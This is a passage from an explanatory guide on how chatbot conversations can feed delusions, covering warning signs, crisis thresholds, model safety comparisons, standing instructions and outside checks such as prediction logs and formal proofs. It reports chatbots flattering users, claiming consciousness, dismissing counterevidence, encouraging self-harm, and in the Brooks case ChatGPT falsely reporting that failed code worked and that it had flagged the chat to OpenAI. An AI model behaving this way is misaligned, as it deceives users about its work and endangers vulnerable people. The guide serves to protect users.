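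Each of the three explanations is probably true for some people. The evidence that chatbots can worsen an illness is stronger than the evidence that they can cause one in a healthy person, because we have transcripts in which a chatbot talks a sick person out of treatment. It makes sense for someone who is losing sleep over a discovery to put the chatbot away, whether it is causing an illness or worsening one.

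### Signs to check

The table lists signs that a user or a friend can look for.

| Sign | What to ask | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises without new outside facts | What did I last learn outside the chat that made this more likely? | Data: experiments, simulations and Claude conversations |
| Special status | Does the chatbot keep telling me that I or my idea are unique? | Data: chat logs, with no comparison group |
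| Objections explained away | Did the last objection change anything? | Data: chat logs and Claude conversations |
| Secrecy | What have I told the chatbot about this that I haven't told any person? | Clinical judgement |
| Lost sleep | How many hours did I sleep each night this week? | Clinical judgement and case reports |
| Withdrawal | Whom have I stopped seeing or replying to? | Clinical judgement and case reports |

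No one has measured how much more common these signs are in harmful loops than in harmless chats, and each has innocent explanations. New parents lose sleep, for example, and novelists keep their drafts to themselves. The signs are stronger evidence of a harmful loop when several appear together, or when they developed over a few weeks rather than being lifelong habits.

**Confidence** is the easiest sign to put into numbers. Suppose the team leader was 60% sure of the four types in March and is 95% sure in May. The odds have risen from 1.5 to 19, and to justify that, the evidence from those two months would need a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 13. If the leader has not gone to any new meetings with the types in mind and has only talked to the chatbot, there is no such evidence. It helps to write down a percentage each week, along with any fact from outside the chat that changed it.

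**Special status.** A chatbot may tell a user that nobody else has thought of something, but it normally can't see other people's conversations. In the case that Shah and Morrin describe, GPT-4o had no basis for telling the patient he was "the first person I've seen" turn a drug trip into a spiritual awakening with an AI. Users may also see the chatbot itself as special. All 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues treated their chatbot as a person, and many worried that their own "conscious" version would be erased.

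**Objections.** One of the 19 users showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people the user knew that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed them, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something others wanted to suppress. After that, any attempt to talk the user out of it could look like part of the suppression. The team leader's rule about second types worked the same way. A chatbot can also explain away a user's question about their own health. When the man in the case report asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

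**Secrecy.** Augustin and colleagues advise clinicians to ask whether patients have told a chatbot about beliefs they haven't told other people. Using a chatbot privately is normal, so the concern is a belief that the person has told only the chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents learned what she had been discussing with a chatbot only after they confiscated her phone. They found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers.

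**Sleep and withdrawal.** That girl had not slept for a week when her parents took her to hospital, and the other two case reports also describe severe sleep loss. Sleep loss could be a cause of the illness, an early symptom, or the result of chatting all night. Feeling full of energy after three hours of sleep is more worrying than feeling exhausted, because a reduced need for sleep is typical of mania. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also lists withdrawal from people and attention narrowing around the chatbot as warning signs, and stresses that trouble tends to build over days or weeks. Message timestamps can show how late someone has been chatting, which they may not remember accurately.

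The team leader shows one of these signs, rising confidence. If the leader sleeps well, has shown the document to colleagues and takes their objections seriously, the problem is a weak framework that needs an audit, and the leader doesn't need to see a doctor.

### When to stop and see a clinician

No study has tested where to draw these lines, so they rest on judgement.

- **Stop discussing the idea with the chatbot** if confidence keeps rising without outside facts, or if the chatbot has started to explain why other people can't understand. Do the same before anything hard to undo, such as resigning, spending savings or ending a relationship.
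- **See a doctor within days** if the idea is costing you sleep, if you can't put it down long enough to work or eat properly, or if people who know you well say that you have changed. Don't stop or change any medication because of something a chatbot wrote.
- **Get emergency help now** if someone is thinking of suicide or of hurting another person, has hardly slept for several nights, hears voices, or seems confused. Fever with confusion is also an emergency, because a physical illness can cause both. In the US, people can call or text 988 to reach a crisis line.

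A chatbot is a poor substitute for that help. In the 19 logs, after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% they encouraged or enabled self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Most of the chatbots were older models. Newer ones may do better, but it is risky to rely on that in a crisis.

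People who have had psychosis or mania have reason to act sooner. Østergaard told NR Times that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Such people could agree in advance with a relative or doctor on which signs mean they should stop. After the man in the case report went into hospital, his care plan included "no ChatGPT", and with his consent this rule stayed in place while he was at home between hospital stays. He recovered, but he also stopped taking psychedelics and had several weeks of treatment, so nobody can say how much the ban helped.

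Arguing with someone who shows these signs may not help. Mehta and colleagues cite work with patients suggesting that contradicting a delusion often fails. Augustin and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians dealing with delusions in a crisis mostly ask what the person believes and how it is affecting their life. A friend can do the same, starting with sleep and food, which are easier to discuss than whether the discovery is real. The friend could say, "You've been up since Tuesday, and I'd like to come with you to the doctor," without either person having to concede an argument.

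The chat log is worth keeping, even if it is embarrassing. Augustin and colleagues point out that a clinician can use it to see when a belief began and how it grew, which patients may find hard to recall.

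## Choosing and setting up the assistant

Most conversations in those 19 people's logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026. Someone starting today can choose a different model, set its tone, memory and standing instructions, and decide how long to let a conversation run. The choice of model seems to matter most, and researchers have studied it the most.

### Which model

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the same conversation. A researcher first played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 went along with this belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

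The researchers then gave the five models the transcript as though each model had written Anima's lines, and added one of 16 test messages. In one, Lee wants to stop taking his medication. They also sent 12 of the messages after only the first 50 turns and, separately, with no earlier conversation. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four safe ones, such as pointing Lee to outside help.

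| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Each of the top three models differed significantly from each of the bottom two, but there were no significant differences within either group. The test was small, with one reply per model for nearly every combination. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises it for using an adaptive script and for leaving AI itself out of the delusion. Neither objection is very strong. Lee's lines did adapt to the chatbot's, but all five models then got the same transcript. And a chatbot called Anima that claims to be conscious is surely part of the delusion.

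*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among six models. Its 30 simulated users, based on 40 real cases, each grew more distressed over 16 turns, once with a delusion and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. With users who were distressed but not deluded, every model stayed below 6%. A chatbot that responds sensibly to ordinary troubles may therefore still respond badly to a delusion, and testing it on everyday questions won't reveal this.

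The newest model is not always the safest. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. A model's size, release date and use of extra reasoning did not reliably predict how it behaved, and every model family, including GPT and Claude, often showed behaviours linked to delusions.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in *Lost in Delusion*, perhaps partly because a language model played the users in that study. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real people push back more when a chatbot challenges them, while its main simulator, a GPT model, did not. Aquilina and colleagues used a different simulator, but if it had the same weakness, the better models may have looked firm partly because the simulated users put little pressure on them.

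Someone with a business plan is unlikely to claim to be running a simulation, but models also differed widely on ordinary subjects in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and in the study Hedrih describes. A newer version can be better, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on relationship questions, but nearly every model in Parikh's test agreed with the user more after the user announced a decision. It makes sense to pick a model that has done well in more than one independent test, then test it yourself as described below.

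### The app and developer access

Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for programmers, because it lets software send thousands of messages automatically. The app that ordinary people use may add hidden instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). At Princeton University, research assistants copied messages by hand between the ChatGPT website and another model, Kimi K2, which played the user. They ran 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience through GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as overt praise or escalation, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

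GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, though the difference was smaller. Testing through the API therefore exaggerated GPT-5's advantage. In the app, GPT-4o still showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of overt praise per reply even there. The two graders agreed only moderately, although the main results held with either grader's scores. Nicholls and colleagues also used an API, without any hidden instructions, so the gap between their two groups of models could be smaller for people who use the apps.

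Test results can also go out of date quickly. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour when tested through the API. By early October, the ratio had reversed, although the API, model name and opening messages were the same. A user who chose or rejected GPT-5 because of the August result would soon have been relying on outdated information.

### Free and paid versions

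*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, 2026) is the best-known comparison of free and paid ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 similar messages that didn't. In August 2025 they sent each message once to free ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to the paid version of GPT-5. Clinicians then rated the 474 replies as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate, without knowing which version had written them.

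News reports of this study are easy to misread. The figure in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, compares the free version's responses to psychotic messages with its responses to ordinary ones, not with the paid version's responses. The matching figure for paid GPT-5 is about 8.5, so by this measure the free version did about three times worse, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6 times. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 for the free version and nine for GPT-5, from a second analysis that treated each version separately.

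All of these figures are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate (an invented figure), 26 times the odds would mean that about 58% of replies to psychotic messages were inappropriate.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was not statistically significant, whereas the Princeton audit found GPT-5 much better. One study used single messages and the other used 20 turns, which could explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues collected their replies on August 28 and 29, between the two API tests with opposite results, so the model may also have changed. Paying for ChatGPT probably reduced the risk at that time, but paying users still didn't get reliably good responses.

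### Tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in Nature in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Aquilina and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that such training makes a model more likely to validate false beliefs.

Training changes the network itself, while choosing "friendly" in a settings menu normally just adds a line to the context, so the two could have very different effects. Nicholls and colleagues rated warmth separately from risk and found that they did not consistently go together. GPT-4o was among the riskiest of the five models and had the lowest warmth. The safer models often drew on their established relationship with Lee to get him to accept help. Cheng and colleagues found that a cold tone doesn't protect the user much either.

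In *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls told 404 Media that the more people like a model and think of it as an entity, the more they may come to trust it, even when it is wrong. A name and a shared history can also change the replies. When Lee declared his love to Grok in a first message, it answered that it had no emotions. When the researchers changed the message to call it "Anima" and mention discoveries they had made together, Grok declared its love in return. A pleasant tone is probably fine for thinking out loud, but it's better not to test an idea on a chatbot that is playing a character who cares about you.

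### Memory

In their experiments on stored profiles, Bhattacharjee, Jain and their colleagues found that chatbots often agree with users more when given information about them, though how much more depends on the model. The newer studies of delusions add little evidence on this. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test it because they used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

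Users can do the same when they want an idea judged. Memory is more useful for chores, where it saves people from explaining again that they don't eat meat. Anyone who leaves it on can review the stored notes and delete the conclusions but keep the facts. The team leader can keep "manages nine people" but should delete "Ruth is a Guardian". Some chatbots can also draw on old conversations directly, so deleting a note may not be enough, and a temporary chat is safer for anything important.

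### Length of conversation

GPT-4o's average risk score in the test with Lee was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied being conscious in its first reply, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full transcript. Gemini's risk score also rose significantly. Grok already scored 1.65 on the first message, so its score had little room to rise. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok told him how to block their messages and change his phone number.

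Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer as the transcript got longer. A long conversation contains more signs that something is wrong, and these two models responded to them instead of continuing the story. Length alone therefore doesn't make a model less safe. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long run of unrelated questions slightly reduced agreement.

The results from real logs are less reassuring. When Moore, Mock and colleagues added 350 more messages of history before a user's suicidal message, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. In the logs of the 19 users, Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. This could mean that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or that people talk longer with a chatbot that declares its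 love.

Asking the chatbot to be more honest partway through a conversation may not help for long. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports that models affirmed simulated users' delusional claims during a conversation but correctly criticised the same claims when given them alone. An instruction to "be honest" in the fourth turn produced clear objections, but the models were affirming the claims again within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. The study was small, used mostly Claude Haiku 5.5, and didn't test that explanation. However, Mehta and colleagues also found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence keeping a delusion going.

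When a long chat has produced a claim that matters, it is better to copy the claim alone into a fresh conversation than to ask for an honest opinion in the old one. Including a summary written by the chatbot would carry over its earlier agreement. There is no known safe number of turns. It makes sense to restart when you want a judgement, but someone drafting a novel has no reason to keep doing so.

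### Writing a standing instruction

Most chatbots have a settings box for standing instructions, which the software adds to the context of every conversation. These instructions apply from the start, unlike a request made partway through, but they are only a few lines, and the rest of the context can outweigh them.

Short warnings can help. In a Mount Sinai test reported by Medical Economics (2025), chatbots produced false medical information in up to 83% of simulated cases. Simple cautionary prompts reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. An instruction not to be sycophantic also helped in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues.

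The content of the warning also matters. Aquilina and colleagues tried several ways of making a model stop and think before each reply. The model confirmed fewer delusions when it checked for delusional beliefs and then wrote itself advice on how to respond, but not when it assessed the user's distress. Even with the check for delusions, it suggested outside help less often to users with delusions than to users without them. An instruction should therefore describe both the situation and how to respond to it. It will probably work less well in the models that most need it, because those models were also unreliable at recognising delusions.

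Software can also adjust a chatbot's replies as a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated 34-turn conversations between a chatbot and users modelled on real Reddit posters. Delusion-related language increased in the simulated users based on people who often posted about experiences such as paranoia, but stayed level or fell in the others. The increase was much smaller when a separate program calculated a running score of this language at every turn and the chatbot's replies took the score into account. An instruction that a user types once involves no such scoring, so the study is little evidence of whether one would help.

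Here is a sample instruction based on these findings and the earlier ones. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

> 1. When I state an opinion, turn it into a neutral question and answer that.
> 2. Give the strongest facts on each side. If one side has none, say so.
> 3. List the facts I haven't given you that could change your answer.
> 4. Change your answer if I bring a new fact or a better argument, but not because I repeat myself.
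> 5. Be kind about how I feel, and keep that separate from whether I'm right.
> 6. If I say that I have a special mission, that people are hiding the truth from me, or that I hardly need sleep, don't build on it. Say that it can be a sign of illness and suggest a person I could call.

Line 1 has the model do the rewriting that Dubois and colleagues tested, for the times when you forget to ask a question yourself.

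Line 2 is a request for facts because, in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed people's views more than flattery did. The line's second sentence gives the chatbot an alternative to inventing an objection.

Line 3 is for quarrels and plans, where the user may have left out the most important fact without noticing.

Line 4 is there because an instruction to stand firm can go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at revising its answers when there is good reason to. Someone who has just found and read the lease needs a chatbot that will take the new evidence into account.

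Line 5 allows comfort without a verdict, as in the earlier request for sympathy.

Line 6 lists specific signs and what to do about them, following Aquilina and colleagues. It is best to write this line while well, perhaps with a relative, and to add any signs from a past episode. Someone becoming ill can easily delete it, so it doesn't replace an agreement with another person.

### Testing it with a claim and its opposite

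Pick a claim on which the evidence is mixed and you don't mind the answer. The planner might use these two messages:

- "I'm convinced that repair shops do better in small towns than in cities."
- "I'm convinced that repair shops do better in cities than in small towns."

To test a standing instruction, a user can send the same prompts with it on and then with it off, each in a fresh conversation, and compare the conclusions while ignoring the tone.

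| Reply to "small towns" | Reply to "cities" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The chatbot is following the user. |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | It is objecting to whatever the user claims, which is just as uninformative. |
| Agrees | Disagrees | It gives the same answer whichever side the user takes. |
| Disagrees | Agrees | The same, with the opposite answer. |
| "It depends" | "It depends" | This is a good sign if both replies name the same missing facts. |

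If the results are the same with the instruction off, the instruction has no effect on this subject. One pair proves little, because a chatbot that agreed or disagreed at random would give consistent answers half the time. Five consistent pairs would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, or (1/2)^5, so it's worth trying five different claims.

The next step is to send one of the pairs again at the end of two long conversations, where the earlier text can weaken the instruction's effect, and once more with memory on if you normally use it. It's worth repeating the test every month or two, even if the model's name hasn't changed. Consistent answers can still be wrong. A chatbot that always favours small towns would pass even if it were wrong about repair shops.

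### What the settings can't change

Naveed and Fain found that telling a chatbot to put accuracy first doesn't necessarily change more minds. Users who dislike the replies can also turn off the instruction or switch to a more agreeable model, and they're probably most tempted to do so when the objections feel uncomfortably true.

Settings also can't let the chatbot check what the user reports. In one of the Princeton conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to get help, as a safe chatbot should. The user eventually wrote that they were calling a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then that they had reached the hospital, all while still chatting. GPT-5 responded positively to each message, though none of these events had happened.

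## Checking conclusions outside the conversation

GPT-5 couldn't detect that there was no ambulance, because all its information about the user came from the user. Anyone in the same room would have known at once. Reality testing, which is much older than chatbots, provides this kind of outside check.

### Where reality testing comes from

Sigmund Freud introduced the term "reality testing" in 1911 for the ability to tell what exists outside your mind from what exists only in it. He later suggested that movement helps us do this. For example, a lamp disappears from view when you turn your head, but a worry stays. Psychoanalysts considered losing the ability to test reality a mark of psychosis.

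Cognitive therapists turned it into a procedure. In 1952 Aaron Beck, the American psychiatrist who later founded cognitive therapy, described treating a man who believed that FBI agents were watching him. Beck had the man look closely at how each supposed agent behaved, and he gradually ruled them out. Therapists who treat psychosis in this tradition work roughly like this:

1. The patient rates how strongly they hold the belief and lists the evidence for it.
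2. Patient and therapist look for other explanations of the same evidence.
3. They design a test that should turn out differently if the belief is false, and agree beforehand what each result would mean.
4. The patient carries out the test and rates the belief again.

In the 1990s Paul Chadwick and colleagues described a man who believed he knew what people were about to say. His therapist played video recordings, paused them, and asked him what came next. He kept getting it wrong, and concluded that he didn't have the power. The case is unusually clear-cut. In 2014 Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled the trials of cognitive therapy for psychosis and found only a small average effect on symptoms such as delusions, so one good test won't necessarily shift a firm belief.

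The third step is the most useful for ordinary thinking. A person who decides what a result means after seeing it can nearly always interpret it in a way that preserves the belief, as the team leader did with the rule about second types. The therapist also matters because they heard the agreement and don't need the belief to be true. Augustin and colleagues point out that delusions built with a chatbot develop without the reality testing that friends or professionals normally provide. Someone using a chatbot as a thinking partner has to deliberately involve another person to provide it.

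Therapists also choose tests that do no harm if the belief is false. Eugene Torres asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from a tall building, and testing that belief by jumping would have killed him. Anyone who has the warning signs of a harmful loop should let a clinician design the tests.

### Seven checks, from least to most independent

| Check | What it still shares with the original chat | What it can catch |
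|---|---|---|
| Asking again in the same chat | The whole context, including the chatbot's earlier agreement | Slips in arithmetic or wording |
| A fresh conversation | The same model and your description | Agreement carried over from earlier messages |
| Another company's model | Much of the training text and your description | Mistakes peculiar to one model |
| A primary source, such as the lease | Your choice of what to look up | False claims about what the source contains |
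| A knowledgeable person with no stake | Your description, unless they look for themselves | Problems you didn't know to ask about |
| A prediction | Your choice of what to predict | Ideas that explain only the past |
| An experiment | Your choice of what to change | Wrong ideas about causes |

The table lists checks from least to most independent, rather than by accuracy. A good lawyer will find more wrong with a lease than a sloppy experiment will. But checks that share a mistake can all miss it, so it's usually better to move down the table than to repeat a check near the top.

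When checking a conclusion against a primary source, it helps to read the whole relevant part, because a chatbot's quotations can all be accurate and still mislead. Chandra and colleagues' simulations showed that this can happen even to users who know about flattery. When checking with another person, it helps to share the claim without the chatbot's prose and ask what they would want to see before believing it.

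When you test a prediction you only watch what happens, whereas in an experiment you change something yourself. The team leader could turn the prediction into an experiment by tossing a coin for each upcoming change of plan and announcing the change two weeks early if the coin lands heads. If people speak up more after the early announcements, the timing is probably the cause, because the coin toss doesn't depend on how popular a change is.

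### Why two models can make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages and books, so a myth common in that text can end up in all of them. Developers also use similar methods to train them into assistants, and sometimes train one model on another's output. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

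In the section on pressure-testing, the discerning chatbot approved 80% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones, so its approval raised the chance that the repair shop plan was sound from 20% to 40%. Suppose a second opinion comes from another company's model, which has the same approval rates and also approves the plan.

- If its errors are independent of the first model's, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 30, and the chance rises to 64%.
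- If it always gives the same verdict as the first, it adds nothing, and the chance stays at 40%.
- If it repeats the first verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, it approves 90% of the sound plans that the first approved and 65% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, and the chance rises to 48%.

Nobody knows which of these is closest for business plans, but a second model's agreement is probably much weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful, because at least one model must be wrong and you can look into why.

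### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. Hill and Freedman (2025) told his story in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*. The conversation began after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When Brooks criticised how physicists model the world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within hours it was calling his vague idea about numbers that change over time "revolutionary".

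Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Futurism quotes one request, in which he asked it to be honest and say whether he sounded crazy or delusional. It replied, "Not even remotely crazy." If the chatbot would have reassured him whether or not the theory was sound, each reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 1, and even fifty of them together gave him no evidence that the theory was sound.

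Brooks also asked for proof, which was the right thing to do. ChatGPT wrote real programs intended to break the encryption that protects payments, and when they failed, it reported success. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune's Chinese edition that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. The reported success and the supposed flags looked like outside checks, but they existed only as text in the chat.

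Brooks could have tested the encryption claim in an evening. A friend, even one who knew no mathematics, could have encrypted a short sentence with standard software, kept the key, and asked Brooks to recover the sentence. If he couldn't, the method didn't work.

The outside checks Brooks did try were weak. His best friend, Louis, replied "You might be onto something!" and got drawn in, along with others who hoped for jobs in the new business. They had a stake in the theory and no way to judge it. Brooks also wrote to security agencies and experts, and almost nobody answered. Silence proves little, because experts ignore most unsolicited messages, including good ones, but ChatGPT told him nobody answered because his findings were too serious. One mathematician at a US federal agency did reply, and asked for proof that the method worked.

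Finally, Brooks described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it admitted that the work wasn't real. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of mania and noted Brooks's cannabis use. Brooks's therapist didn't think he had been psychotic.

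Starting a new conversation probably helped Brooks more than switching to Gemini did. Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from his ChatGPT conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. A new conversation with ChatGPT, with memory off, might therefore have had the same effect as the one with Gemini.

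Gemini's answer was also a weaker test than it appears. Gemini had only a description of the theory and its supposed powers, with no proof to examine, and very few people who report such discoveries in a chat have made one. It could have given the same answer to someone who had made a real discovery. The answer was enough for Brooks, who had lost sight of how unlikely his story was, but it couldn't have settled a case where the claim might be true.

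### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is correct, and other people knew that within about a day. Yet a one-sentence description, that a person talking to a chatbot had solved perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, sounds no more plausible than Brooks's theory.

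They knew because it was a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds:

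1. **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it on their own machines and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two separate tools compared the theorem it proves with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

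Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but the verdicts came from the checkers, so Claude was not judging its own work. Anyone who distrusted Claude could run the same programs without it.

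Brooks and Alpöge both had a huge claim and a chatbot that supported it. Alpöge also had training, which Brooks lacked and which surely helped in finding the proof. But nobody had to take Alpöge's word or Claude's, because Alpöge had something that strangers could run and that would have failed if the claim were false.

Even a perfect checker verifies only the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI published with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so. Xena also gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is trivially false because it doesn't exclude zero.

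The same mistake is common outside mathematics. The planner asks 50 neighbours whether the town needs a repair shop, and 45 say yes. Their answers show that they like the idea of a shop, but the plan can seem to have passed a test of whether enough people will pay for repairs. It helps to write the claim and the test side by side and ask whether the claim could be false even if the test succeeds.

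### Keeping a prediction log

The team leader can test the claim that Guardians go quiet to protect what works by writing down what should happen next if it is true, then checking whether that happens. This is the closest equivalent to a proof checker for claims of this kind. Each entry in a prediction log needs the date, the prediction, a probability, and the day the answer will be known.

Suppose the leader writes ten predictions based on the four types, all at 90% confidence. The table below shows four of them, and its last two columns give the penalty for each at 90% and what it would have been at 60%.

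| Prediction, written June 1 | Known by | Came true? | Penalty at 90% | Penalty at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth won't comment when I announce the new software. | June 4 | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| At least two Guardians will ask to delay the office move. | June 12 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The project with no Connector will miss its deadline. | June 20 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Amir will hand in the June accounts late. | June 30 | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |

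The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. The average penalty is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If six of the leader's ten predictions came true, the scores are

at 90%: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 3.30 / 10 = 0.33

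at 60%: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 2.40 / 10 = 0.24

Someone who knew nothing and wrote 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the leader did worse than a person with no framework at all. The squaring causes this, since it makes a confident miss very expensive. If the leader writes the same probability p every time, and a share q of the predictions comes true, the score splits into two parts:

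Brier score = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, that is 0.09 + 0.24. The first part is the penalty for overconfidence, which disappears if the leader writes 60%. The second comes from not knowing which six would come true. Exaggerating or playing down your confidence can only add to the first part, so people have a reason to write what they really expect.

Ten predictions are enough to expose a large error but not a small one. If ten independent predictions made with 90% confidence really were 90% likely, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time, and eight or fewer about 26% of the time. A leader who got eight right would therefore have no reason to worry yet.

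A good score doesn't show that the framework is true, because easy predictions score well under any theory. It helps to look for events that the framework and its rival predict differently. Suppose the Guardians have a 90% chance of going quiet under the framework, even if they hear about a change two weeks early, but only a 20% chance under the rival explanation, "late news". The leader tells them early, and they speak up. That had a 10% chance under the framework and an 80% chance under its rival, a likelihood ratio of 1/8. If the leader was 95% sure of the framework, and one of these two explanations is right, the leader's confidence should fall to about 70%.

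Predictions should also be worded so that someone else can check them. A leader who wants "Ruth will be difficult about it" to come true can interpret her behaviour that way, but a colleague who hasn't seen the log can check whether Ruth commented. That colleague should also score the predictions, rather than the chatbot that helped invent the types.

### Can a chatbot do the testing?

Gemini freed Brooks from a false belief, and there is good experimental evidence that chatbots can do this for other people. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then gave them tailored counterevidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average,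 so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell as well.

The paper's result still appears to hold, despite errors found since publication. In June 2026 Science published a warning to readers, which Phelan reproduces in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues hadn't applied their screening criteria consistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected files in September, which cover 2,044 people with complete ratings and still show a fall of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two of their own experiments.

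Later studies mostly agree with the original:

- *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes.
- An experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised by ScienceUpFirst, found that it didn't matter whether they thought a person or an AI was writing.
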